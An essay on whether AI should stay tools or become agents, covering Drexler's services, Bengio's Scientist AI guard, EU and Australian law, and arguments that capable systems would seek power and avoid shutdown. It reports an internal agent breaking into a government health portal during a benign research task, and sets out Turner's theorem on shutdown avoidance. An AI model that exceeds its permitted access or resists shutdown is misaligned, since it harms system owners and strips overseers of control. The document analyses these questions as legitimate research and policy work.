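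Even a language model trained only to predict text can be used this way. If the text states a goal, the model continues it roughly as a person with that goal might. Gwern writes that the danger of agents arising inside tools seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents. Making the loop reliable over hundreds of steps is much harder than writing it, but developers who improve the underlying model do much of that work for everyone who uses it.

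### How far the shift has gone

Some organisations began turning tools into agents before chatbots became common. By Gwern's account, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards choices for their results. The US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that operational pressure was leading those pilots to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. He adds that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would audit only afterwards. He picked these cases to support his argument, so they don't show how common the change was.

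Bengio and colleagues observed that by 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on general agents, meant to plan and act on their own in almost every task that people perform. This aim is not evidence of how much useful work the companies' agents complete. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems.

Agents can also cost more to build. Gwern grants that a system that makes more of its own choices is harder to design and can require much more computation to train, though he expects better results in the end. A firm whose tool already does the job may not find an agent worth the expense.

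Under Amdahl's law, the steps of a process that stay slow limit how much speeding up the other steps can help. If a software firm uses agents to write code but people still decide what to build and review the code, faster coding may only lengthen the queue of work waiting for those people. A manager could conclude that agents are worth less than they seem, or could decide to automate the review as well.

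### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler expected AI to automate nearly everything, including AI research, but denied that this required a general agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which many systems with bounded tasks together do whatever an AGI could do.

Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which takes in a text, produces a translation and then stops. It would translate better if it knew more psychology, history and chemistry, so its developers might give it more knowledge of the world than any person has. If they train it for both quality and efficiency, the training penalises any computation it spends on something else. Drexler concludes that vast knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour.

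In Drexler's model, a single service may do only one job, such as translation, and generality comes from services that build other services. When a client wants something new, some services interpret the request and ask for clarification, others design, build and test a system, and others monitor it in use and gather data for the next version. Researchers automate these jobs one by one. Drexler reasons that AI can in time automate every human task, including those that make up AI research, so machines can eventually do most of the work in this process. AI would then improve AI faster and faster without any single system rewriting itself. Some of the products would be agents, but their tasks would be limited, and developers could test each one before releasing it.

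Drexler also proposes a way to stop advisers from manipulating their clients. Suppose plan A would be worth 10 to a client who followed it, but she is only 30% likely to accept it. Plan B would be worth 6, and she is 90% likely to accept it. An adviser trained to produce results in the world scores A at 3 (0.3 × 10) and B at 5.4 (0.9 × 6), and it can raise either score by overselling the plan. Drexler would instead train it on how much each plan would be worth if the client followed it. A then scores 10 and B scores 6, and persuasion can't change either score. Karnofsky's planner avoided manipulation in much the same way. Drexler warns that competition could undo this remedy, because developers who measure success by demand will end up favouring advice that appeals to clients over advice that helps them.

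Gwern would object that separate services are less useful than one agent that can act immediately. Drexler agrees where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence and financial trading, and he expects software to take direct control there. Strategic decisions allow more time, and governments revise even their nuclear strategies over years, although those strategies provide for very fast responses. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one quickly. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep this choice, since giving it up would bring them growing risks and shrinking benefits. His reply works best when the leader can tell a good option from a bad one, and telling them apart was the difficulty in the example of the minister and her planner.

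Another objection is that bounded services can add up to an agent that nobody designed. For example, a company might use one service to set prices, a second to write advertisements and a third to buy advertising space, and adjust all three to increase sales. Each would have a narrow task, but together they would pursue revenue without end and work around obstacles. Drexler concedes that there is no clear boundary between agents and other systems, and calls for more research on when such behaviour emerges. In the meantime, he would rely on separate systems to criticise and test each other's proposals. That safeguard depends on real differences between the systems, so it weakens if many services run on copies of the same model.

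The AI services Drexler describes would also make it easier to build a general agent, and he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. His answer is that the rest of the world would by then have very capable services for advice and security, backed by far more resources than the new agent would have.

Events since 2019 have not matched part of Drexler's account. The leading companies have concentrated on general models equipped with tools, because training on text produced many skills at once. Translation, his example of a separate service, is now one of many things a chatbot does.

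### A scientist without goals

Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building the safeguard into the model itself. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, but it could act only by reporting probabilities, and its training is meant to leave it without goals.

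LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the design, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that current training does the opposite. Developers train assistants to please, which can produce flattery and unintended goals. Language models also learn from text written by people, who have goals of their own, and may pick up habits such as self-preservation.

The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data, and its weight halves for every extra bit needed to write it down. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.7 and gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm, while another has a weight of 0.3 and gives it a 40% chance. The machine would estimate the chance of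 harm at 12.7% (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4), whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would estimate it at 1%.

The design also separates claims from facts. When the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system records as fact only that somebody wrote it. It treats the claim's truth as one possible reason somebody wrote the sentence, alongside the writer's motives, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. A user can then ask what is true as well as what people would say.

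Several restrictions are meant to keep goals from forming. The system trains on a fixed set of data and never receives a reward for what happens after somebody reads its answers. It keeps no memory of earlier questions. Users can also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, so that an election forecast, for example, cannot become more accurate by influencing voters.

The design partly answers Gwern's argument about intelligence. Under Bengio and colleagues' proposal, the system would suggest experiments based on how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and people would carry them out. The system would get much of the benefit of choosing its own data without acting in the world.

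### Using it to check agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose the Scientist AI as a guard. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the agent works for a hospital whose rule is not to disrupt services. Under the 2025 proposal, the guard would proceed as follows:

1. List the plausible meanings of the rule. It might forbid any interruption, or only one that affects patients.
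2. Estimate the probability that the patch would break the rule under at least one of those meanings.
3. Block the patch if the probability is above a set limit.

Using a software guard to check the agent would reduce the delay that worried Gwern. It would not keep the agent a tool, since no person would approve its individual steps. The guard would also have to be at least as capable as the agent, which could make it expensive. *AI Safety* treats the guard as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

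It is uncertain whether anyone can build the full system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the methods for weighting theories only in particular fields, with theories short enough for fairly small networks to handle. In the meantime, they plan to adapt existing language models as guards, though they admit these guards would not be perfectly reliable.

A system built only to predict might also become an agent through its predictions. Suppose a bank will fail if the system forecasts failure and survive if it forecasts survival. Either forecast would prove accurate, so accuracy alone cannot settle which one to publish, and the choice determines whether the bank fails. Asking the system what would happen if nobody saw the forecast avoids this problem, but the bank's managers also need to know what will happen once depositors hear it. A later version of the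 design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), leaves the choice to separate software with explicit rules that people can audit.

The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In simplified notation, its main result is:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, take all the possible predictors that score equally well in training and ask what share of them are dangerous. R is the largest such share at any score. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

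Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor that hid a harmful plan from its guard would have to consistently underestimate the danger on many related questions, and random errors are rarely that consistent. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. Both expectations rest on argument, and the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that separates claims from facts.

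The result covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. LawZero calls it a formal case that depends on assumptions and says it does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. The paper also does not address the safety of agents that people build around the predictor, so it does not rule out the conversion that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025. The design would, however, separate any goals from the predictor by putting them in ordinary code that an inspector can read. This comes close to the separation of calculation from execution that Karnofsky's argument required.

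### What would keep tools as tools

Some AI tools may remain tools because an agent would be hardly any better. If human approval takes up half the time in a process, dropping it doubles the speed, but if it takes up 1%, dropping it gains only about 1%. A drug company that waits years for trial results loses almost no time by letting a chemist choose which compounds to test. Many jobs in science are like this, but few in high-speed trading are.

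Even where agents are much more useful than tools, rules could limit their use, but only if someone can detect violations. The loop that turns a model into an agent is ordinary software, and a customer can write it privately after buying access to the model. An inspector who examined only the model would miss it, so the rules would have to cover whoever runs the finished system. They would also have to apply to competitors. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of a race between competitors, and they hope governments will find it easier to agree if safer systems can already supply many of the benefits.

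Buyers may also prefer tools even when no rule requires them. A hospital that is liable for a wrong dose may want a doctor's signature on every prescription, and its insurer may charge more without one. This preference can last where one buyer's choice puts little pressure on the others. A hospital can keep its doctors in charge whatever the hospital in the next city does, but a trading firm that waits for a person's approval will often lose the trade to a faster rival.

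## Rules for AI used as a tool

Lawmakers have long dealt with dangerous machines, medicines and professional mistakes by making a particular person or firm responsible for them. A hospital does the same when it requires a doctor's signature on every prescription. Most rules for AI borrow this approach, and they depend on four assumptions about the system and the people around it.

### Four assumptions

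Liability law depends on being able to trace a harm to a person or firm. If a ladder snaps, the man who fell can sue the maker, which gives the maker a reason to use better wood. If he can't find out who made the ladder, he gets nothing and the maker loses that reason.

Product-safety rules assume that people can foresee the kinds of harm a product may cause, though not each accident. Engineers know that ladders slip and snap, so they can test for both before anyone buys one. Developers can likewise run a diagnostic program on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses and count its mistakes. Such a test gives little protection against failures nobody thought to look for.

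Human review depends on the reviewer being able to judge what the system produces. A pharmacist can compare a prescribed dose with the patient's weight and spot a misplaced decimal point. A weak chess player who relays an engine's moves can't check them in this way.

Recalls and incident reporting depend on people being able to correct mistakes afterwards. A carmaker that learns of faulty brakes from the first few crashes can recall the rest of the cars. Relying on this method means accepting some early harm to get information, which makes sense only when that harm is small compared with the harm the information prevents.

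One assumption can fail while the others hold. When a surgeon amputates the wrong leg, the harm cannot be undone, but the surgeon can be identified, and hospitals foresee the error well enough to mark the leg beforehand. Lawmakers therefore combine the instruments, hoping that one will work where another fails.

### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies on safety checks, human review and incident reporting, and leaves compensation to other laws. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as a mixture of bans and checks modelled on EU product-safety law.

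The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by their intended use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The next tier down is "high-risk". A system can fall into this tier because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also do so because its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, hiring, policing and the courts. For most other systems, the Act requires little beyond telling people that they are dealing with AI.

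The same language model can therefore fall under very different rules. A restaurant can use it to draft menus with almost no obligations, while a company that sells it for ranking job applicants must meet all the duties for high-risk systems. The company must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test the system's accuracy, build in automatic logging, and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. If the system later causes a serious incident, the company generally has 15 days from learning of it to tell the national authority, and at most 10 if somebody has died. It must also fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules.

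A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk tier if it only does a narrow clerical job, such as sorting application forms by date. This exception does not apply if the system builds profiles of individual people.

### What the law means by human oversight

Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as suits the system and its risks, the overseers must be able to:

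- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure

The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

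Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. An electricity company could let a system run a substation on its own, as long as a trained operator watches it and can shut it down safely. How well this oversight works depends on whether the operator can tell when to step in.

Some American states regulate particular uses more directly. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI when they review whether a treatment is medically necessary, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change the treatment on that ground. The decision must take the patient's own medical history into account.

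A signature doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a simple algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, the doctors had formal authority over every decision but didn't have time to review the claims.

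### Models with no single use

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it cannot be classified by use. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for such models late in the negotiations on the AI Act. Makers of these models must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

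The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The maker must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify models below this threshold as posing systemic risk. Makers of systemic-risk models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

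A threshold of this kind is useful because a company can calculate the number of operations before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But the number is only a rough guide to danger, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, and because the number does not account for the tools and permissions that turn a model into an agent.

The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk AI but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products.

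| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans, such as the one on social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those makers |
| August 2, 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in the listed areas, such as hiring |
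| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

Article 14, the EU's main rule on human oversight of AI tools, is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it does not bind anyone before December 2027.

### Who pays for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for harm from defective products, replaces a directive from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products sold earlier stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both sets for years.

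Under both directives, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software on its own was a product. The new directive settles this by including all software, whether it runs on the buyer's device or the maker's servers, except free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

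The maker of a ladder can usually escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. A software company can't do this if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a needed safety update, as long as the update was within its control. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must also consider whether the product can keep learning after the sale.

Proving a defect in a neural network is difficult for a patient with one lawyer. The directive lets courts order the company to disclose evidence and requires them to presume a defect if it refuses. Courts must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

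Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. Someone whom a hiring program rejected because of her age would have to rely on discrimination law instead, and a company whose trading software lost money on its contract or on national law.

### A triage system that errs

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a program to rank arriving patients by urgency. A fifty-year-old woman comes in with nausea and an aching jaw. The program, whose developers trained it mostly on heart attacks in men, gives her a low rank, and a nurse accepts the ranking. She waits four hours, and her heart suffers permanent damage.

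She can find out who was involved from the hospital's records, which show what the nurse entered, what the program recommended and who accepted the recommendation. The hospital and the software company may well blame each other, but a court can find both. If the company put its program on the market after December 9, 2026, she can make a claim against it under the new directive without proving carelessness.

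The developers could also have foreseen this kind of mistake. Every triage method ranks some sick people too low, and a program is likely to do worse on patients who are rare in its training data. The developers could have measured its errors for women and men separately before selling it. If they didn't, her lawyer has a good argument that the product was defective.

The nurse could judge the ranking because she could examine the patient and order a heart trace, but nurses may not do so consistently. In a department with 200 arrivals a day, a program that ranked 1% of them dangerously low would make ten such errors in five days. Nurses who caught 80% of the errors would miss two. If the same nurses came to trust the program and caught only 20%, they would miss eight, even though their formal power would be unchanged.

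Correcting the error helps every patient except the first. The hospital can search its records for people with similar symptoms, warn other hospitals and go back to its old procedure that afternoon, and the company can retrain the program.

The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so its high-risk duties would suit this case well once they start to apply. Systems already on the market by then come under those duties only if the provider changes the design significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must still comply by a later deadline. Until then, the patient has to rely on medical-device rules, product liability and the hospital's duty of care, which already cover most of what happened to her.

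### An agent in someone else's system

The same laws fit the Medicare incident of June 2026 much less well. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs a portal with statistics about it. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent broke into the portal and took public and non-public data.

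The agency was the injured party. OpenAI later wrote to it that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. Neither the company nor the government found signs that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in an interview that the impact was "relatively minor" but the incident was very serious (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe*, 2026).

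Nobody acted on the break-in when it happened. OpenAI found it in August, during a review of billions of agent runs that began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company took about four more weeks to tell the agency, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. On September 10, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed the agency's mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and the public learned of it on September 24.

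OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). No court has considered the case. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

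People could trace this harm to a company only because the company searched its own records and reported what it found. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government had missed the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted its review to find out why. The agency might never have learned whose agent had broken in if the company had kept no logs or stayed silent.

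It is harder to assess whether the harm was foreseeable. Security experts had warned for years that agents might break into systems, so the general kind of harm was foreseeable. But little about the task, which Marles called benign, suggested it. A regulator who sorted systems by intended use would have ranked research on public spending among the lowest risks.

Checking the agent's answer would not have been enough either, because the fault lay in how the agent got its spending figures. A reviewer who saw only the table could have found the figures accurate and useful. She would have needed to see the agent's steps as it worked. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unplanned internet use. He said this monitoring allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

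The direct harm was easy to correct, since the agency could close the hole and move the data to a better-protected site. But the portal had stayed open to the same attack for almost three months. Rules on reporting breaches mostly bind the organisation that suffers one, because intruders can't be expected to report themselves. An AI company whose agent has broken in by accident often knows more than the victim, but disclosure could damage its reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that disclosure was currently voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

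European law would not clearly have done better. The new Product Liability Directive would not have helped, because OpenAI had not put this agent on the market and the directive compensates only natural persons, not government agencies. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, and it is debatable which category covers an internal evaluation on the open internet.

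### Where the 2026 legal papers see gaps

Legal scholars had begun to examine such problems before the Medicare case became public. Gardhouse and her co-authors find three unstated assumptions in the AI Act: that people can clearly define a system's boundaries when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company involved has a distinct role. These assumptions may hold for a program that reads scans, but Gardhouse and her co-authors think they become fragile when a system chooses its own steps and picks up new tools and information as it works.

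Their opening example is from 2025, when Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A later version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

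Shopkeeping is not one of the AI Act's eight areas, so the high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to an agent like this. If they did, its provider would have to declare how accurate it was. Accuracy is a sensible measure for a program that labels scans, but it is hard to say what it means for an agent that prices most drinks sensibly and also orders fish for the shop. Gardhouse and her co-authors conclude that the Act's performance measures don't suit agents, though robustness comes closest. They also find that the Act's oversight duties fit poorly with systems meant to work largely without people.

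In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) focus on the firm that uses the agent. Regulators hold a bank responsible because they assume that its staff know the risks of what they do and can control them. When a bank uses an agent, the bank sets the goal and the agent chooses how to pursue it. The bank's staff may therefore not know what the agent will do. They may also not know afterwards why it acted as it did, because a model's explanation of its own reasoning may be false.

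Other companies hold much of the missing knowledge. For example, a bank might buy a customer-service agent from a software firm, which built it on a model from an AI developer. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not what the bank will use it for. The bank doesn't know about those failures, and its suppliers may treat them as trade secrets. Some risks can't be attributed to either the developer or the bank, because they arise only when the model is combined with the software firm's additions.

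Reed and colleagues propose keeping the bank primarily responsible while also making its suppliers legally responsible. Each company would be liable in proportion to what it contributed to the risk, what it knew and what it could have prevented. This seems fairer than holding only the bank responsible, and it gives the developer a reason to pass on what it knows. It also makes it harder for an injured customer to bring a claim, since the customer would prefer to sue one company without a dispute over shares. Keeping the bank primarily responsible partly solves this problem.

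Both papers put less trust in correcting problems after they occur. Reed and his co-authors think supervisors will no longer be able to manage risks from such fast and unpredictable systems by looking back at what went wrong, and they want regulation to become more active. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that occasional inspection does not equip regulators to oversee agents and step in when necessary. They also want rules to cover the setting in which an agent works, as well as the model or product. Regulators would need expert staff and access to companies' systems for this, and the paper notes that governments already struggle to pay for such expertise.

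These arguments rest on the structure of the law, and few court cases have tested them. The wider literature also has little empirical work. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, narrowed over 3,000 search results on the governance of agents to 21 peer-reviewed papers and classed only one as empirical. They found a single government framework written specifically for agents, which Singapore published in January 2026.

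### The reply from existing law

The law still applies to a firm when its AI agent takes the final step. A company that uses an agent to buy paper has to pay for it. Reed and his co-authors mention a United Nations model law on automated contracts that binds the user to what the system agreed unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Privacy, consumer and workplace laws likewise apply to a firm's conduct whatever tools it uses.

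Australia relied on this reasoning until recently. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped earlier proposals for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and left the subject to technology-neutral laws. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, the law professor Niloufer Selvadurai welcomed the choice because AI has so many uses, and preferred finding and filling gaps in existing law. The ethicist Rebecca Johnson compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules. In its April 2026 response to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, the Australian Government still called established laws the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

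Three months later the government changed course and said it would seek national AI standards. It did not yet know about the Medicare break-in, so the incident can't have caused the change, though it gave ministers a vivid argument for it. In November ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case and promised a regulator with power to impose penalties. The review only asked officials to consider a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

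Nobody tried to use existing law in court in the Medicare case, so the case is weaker evidence against that law than it looks. A prosecution would still be difficult, because Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person who intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend any such access, and no employee seems to have known about it at the time. A civil claim would not require that intent, but the agency would have had little damage to claim for.

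Selvadurai's method of finding and filling gaps would cover much of this. A duty to report what one's agents have done is a small addition to laws on data breaches. The review also suggested a new offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

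The proposed offence would remove the need to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Foresight would still matter, because a court would have to decide which steps the company should reasonably have taken before the agent did something unexpected. That would be fairly easy in a second Medicare case, because developers have now heard of the first.

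## Would a superhuman system seek control over what it needs? The argument

A court can judge which precautions were reasonable only if people can predict, at least roughly, what an AI system might do. Some researchers predict that a very capable system, whatever its purpose, would seek control over the things it needs and resist anyone who gets in its way.

### Using resources and controlling them

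A superhuman system would run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and someone to pay for them. If its work reached beyond computers, it would also need materials, machines, and people or robots to handle them. It would have to keep running until the work was finished, and it would do better if nobody changed its goal or blocked its actions.

A system can use computing power, energy, money and materials without controlling them. A firm that rents servers uses computing power, but the owner can raise the price or end the contract. Whoever controls the servers can decide what they do even if the owner objects. Control becomes broad when it covers enough of these resources that people could no longer take them back. Companies already arrange for their systems to use resources every day, so the argument has to show that a system would seek broad control.

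### Four premises

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in a 2012 article and in *Superintelligence*. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both thought that someone who knew nothing about a system's final goals should still expect it to try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom added better technology to the list and used the term instrumental convergence for the claim that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means. He combined this claim with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make it kind.

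Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), describes most of these means as forms of power, because a system that survives, learns or gets richer can do more of whatever it aims at. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made power central to the argument in 2021. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), restates Carlsmith's argument as six claims about the period up to 2070. The first two are that powerful agents will become feasible to build and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The last three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

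The claim that some systems will seek power over people can be split into four premises:

1. The system pursues outcomes over time.
2. More resources and less interference help with most outcomes.
3. The system can work this out and act on it.
4. No constraint, cost or risk outweighs the gain.

A system for which all four were true would seek broad control. A critic has to reject only one of them, and most recent criticism disputes the step from the claim that power is useful to the claim that a system would seek it.

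### Does it pursue outcomes?

Here, a system pursues an outcome if it chooses actions that make the outcome more likely and chooses different ones when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. Gallow asks why an intelligent system must have desires, since much technology does useful work without wanting anything except metaphorically. He grants that it must have them only for the sake of argument.

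The argument for this premise is mainly commercial. Tarsney thinks it is an open question whether very capable systems must be agents, but he thinks people will probably choose to build agents, for much the same economic reasons that Gwern gave. A company that wants a system to run a project for months has to train it to keep working towards a result when something goes wrong.

Many versions of the argument also assume that the agent is an expected-utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome a value, weights each value by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. Thorstad notes that AI agents might not fit this model well. Tarsney uses it in his proofs but is sceptical of the standard argument that every sufficiently optimised agent must fit it.

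### Do resources help with most goals?

The informal case for the premise about resources consists mostly of examples. A robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. Bostrom imagined a system whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi. More chips would always help it, and it would often have reason to remove people who might interfere. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics.

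Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace such stories with a proof. Their model has a finite number of states, and actions that lead from one state to another. Each state has a reward, and the agent follows the policy that collects the most reward over time. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

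POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total reward that the best policy collects starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the definition subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E is the average over possible rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

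Suppose a system can either let its operators shut it down for good or stay on and settle permanently into one of three other states. Its reward depends only on the state it ends up in. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and staying on has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

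The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in only six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they say that most reward functions favour an action. They prove that if an agent maximises its long-run average reward, then for any one state where the agent could stay forever, at least as many of these rearrangements favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up there. An agent cannot leave the shutdown state, so the best policies tend to avoid it. The same holds in Pac-Man, where a player who runs into a ghost gets the "game over" screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like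 the game's usual score.

The theorem shows that a tendency to avoid shutdown can come from the layout of the available choices, without any human-like craving for power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal. A later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends part of the theory to policies that are close to optimal. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. They construct a small world in which the option with more POWER is the best first move for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because for the others it is a detour.

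The theorem also assumes very little about goals, which makes it general but limits what it can predict. It counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards to get particular behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to choose rewards that avoid the bad incentives. The theorem doesn't describe what training produces, either. A network rewarded for helpful answers could end up with some other goal, or with no stable goal.

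### Thorstad's case against the theorem

Thorstad doubts that the theorem supports any prediction of a takeover. Avoiding shutdown matters most once a system is already doing something terrible and people want to stop it. The theorem gives a reason to expect the system to resist then, but it doesn't explain why the system was doing something terrible. A defender could reply that the system would take over to keep its options open. But people also create options, and a world without people might offer fewer.

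In one objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. A system that enters Dreamland can move freely between these states but can never leave. Suppose there are 97 Dreamland states and the same three states for a system that stays on. By the same counting as before, Dreamland is best in 97 cases out of 100. If counting states predicted behaviour, engineers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland.

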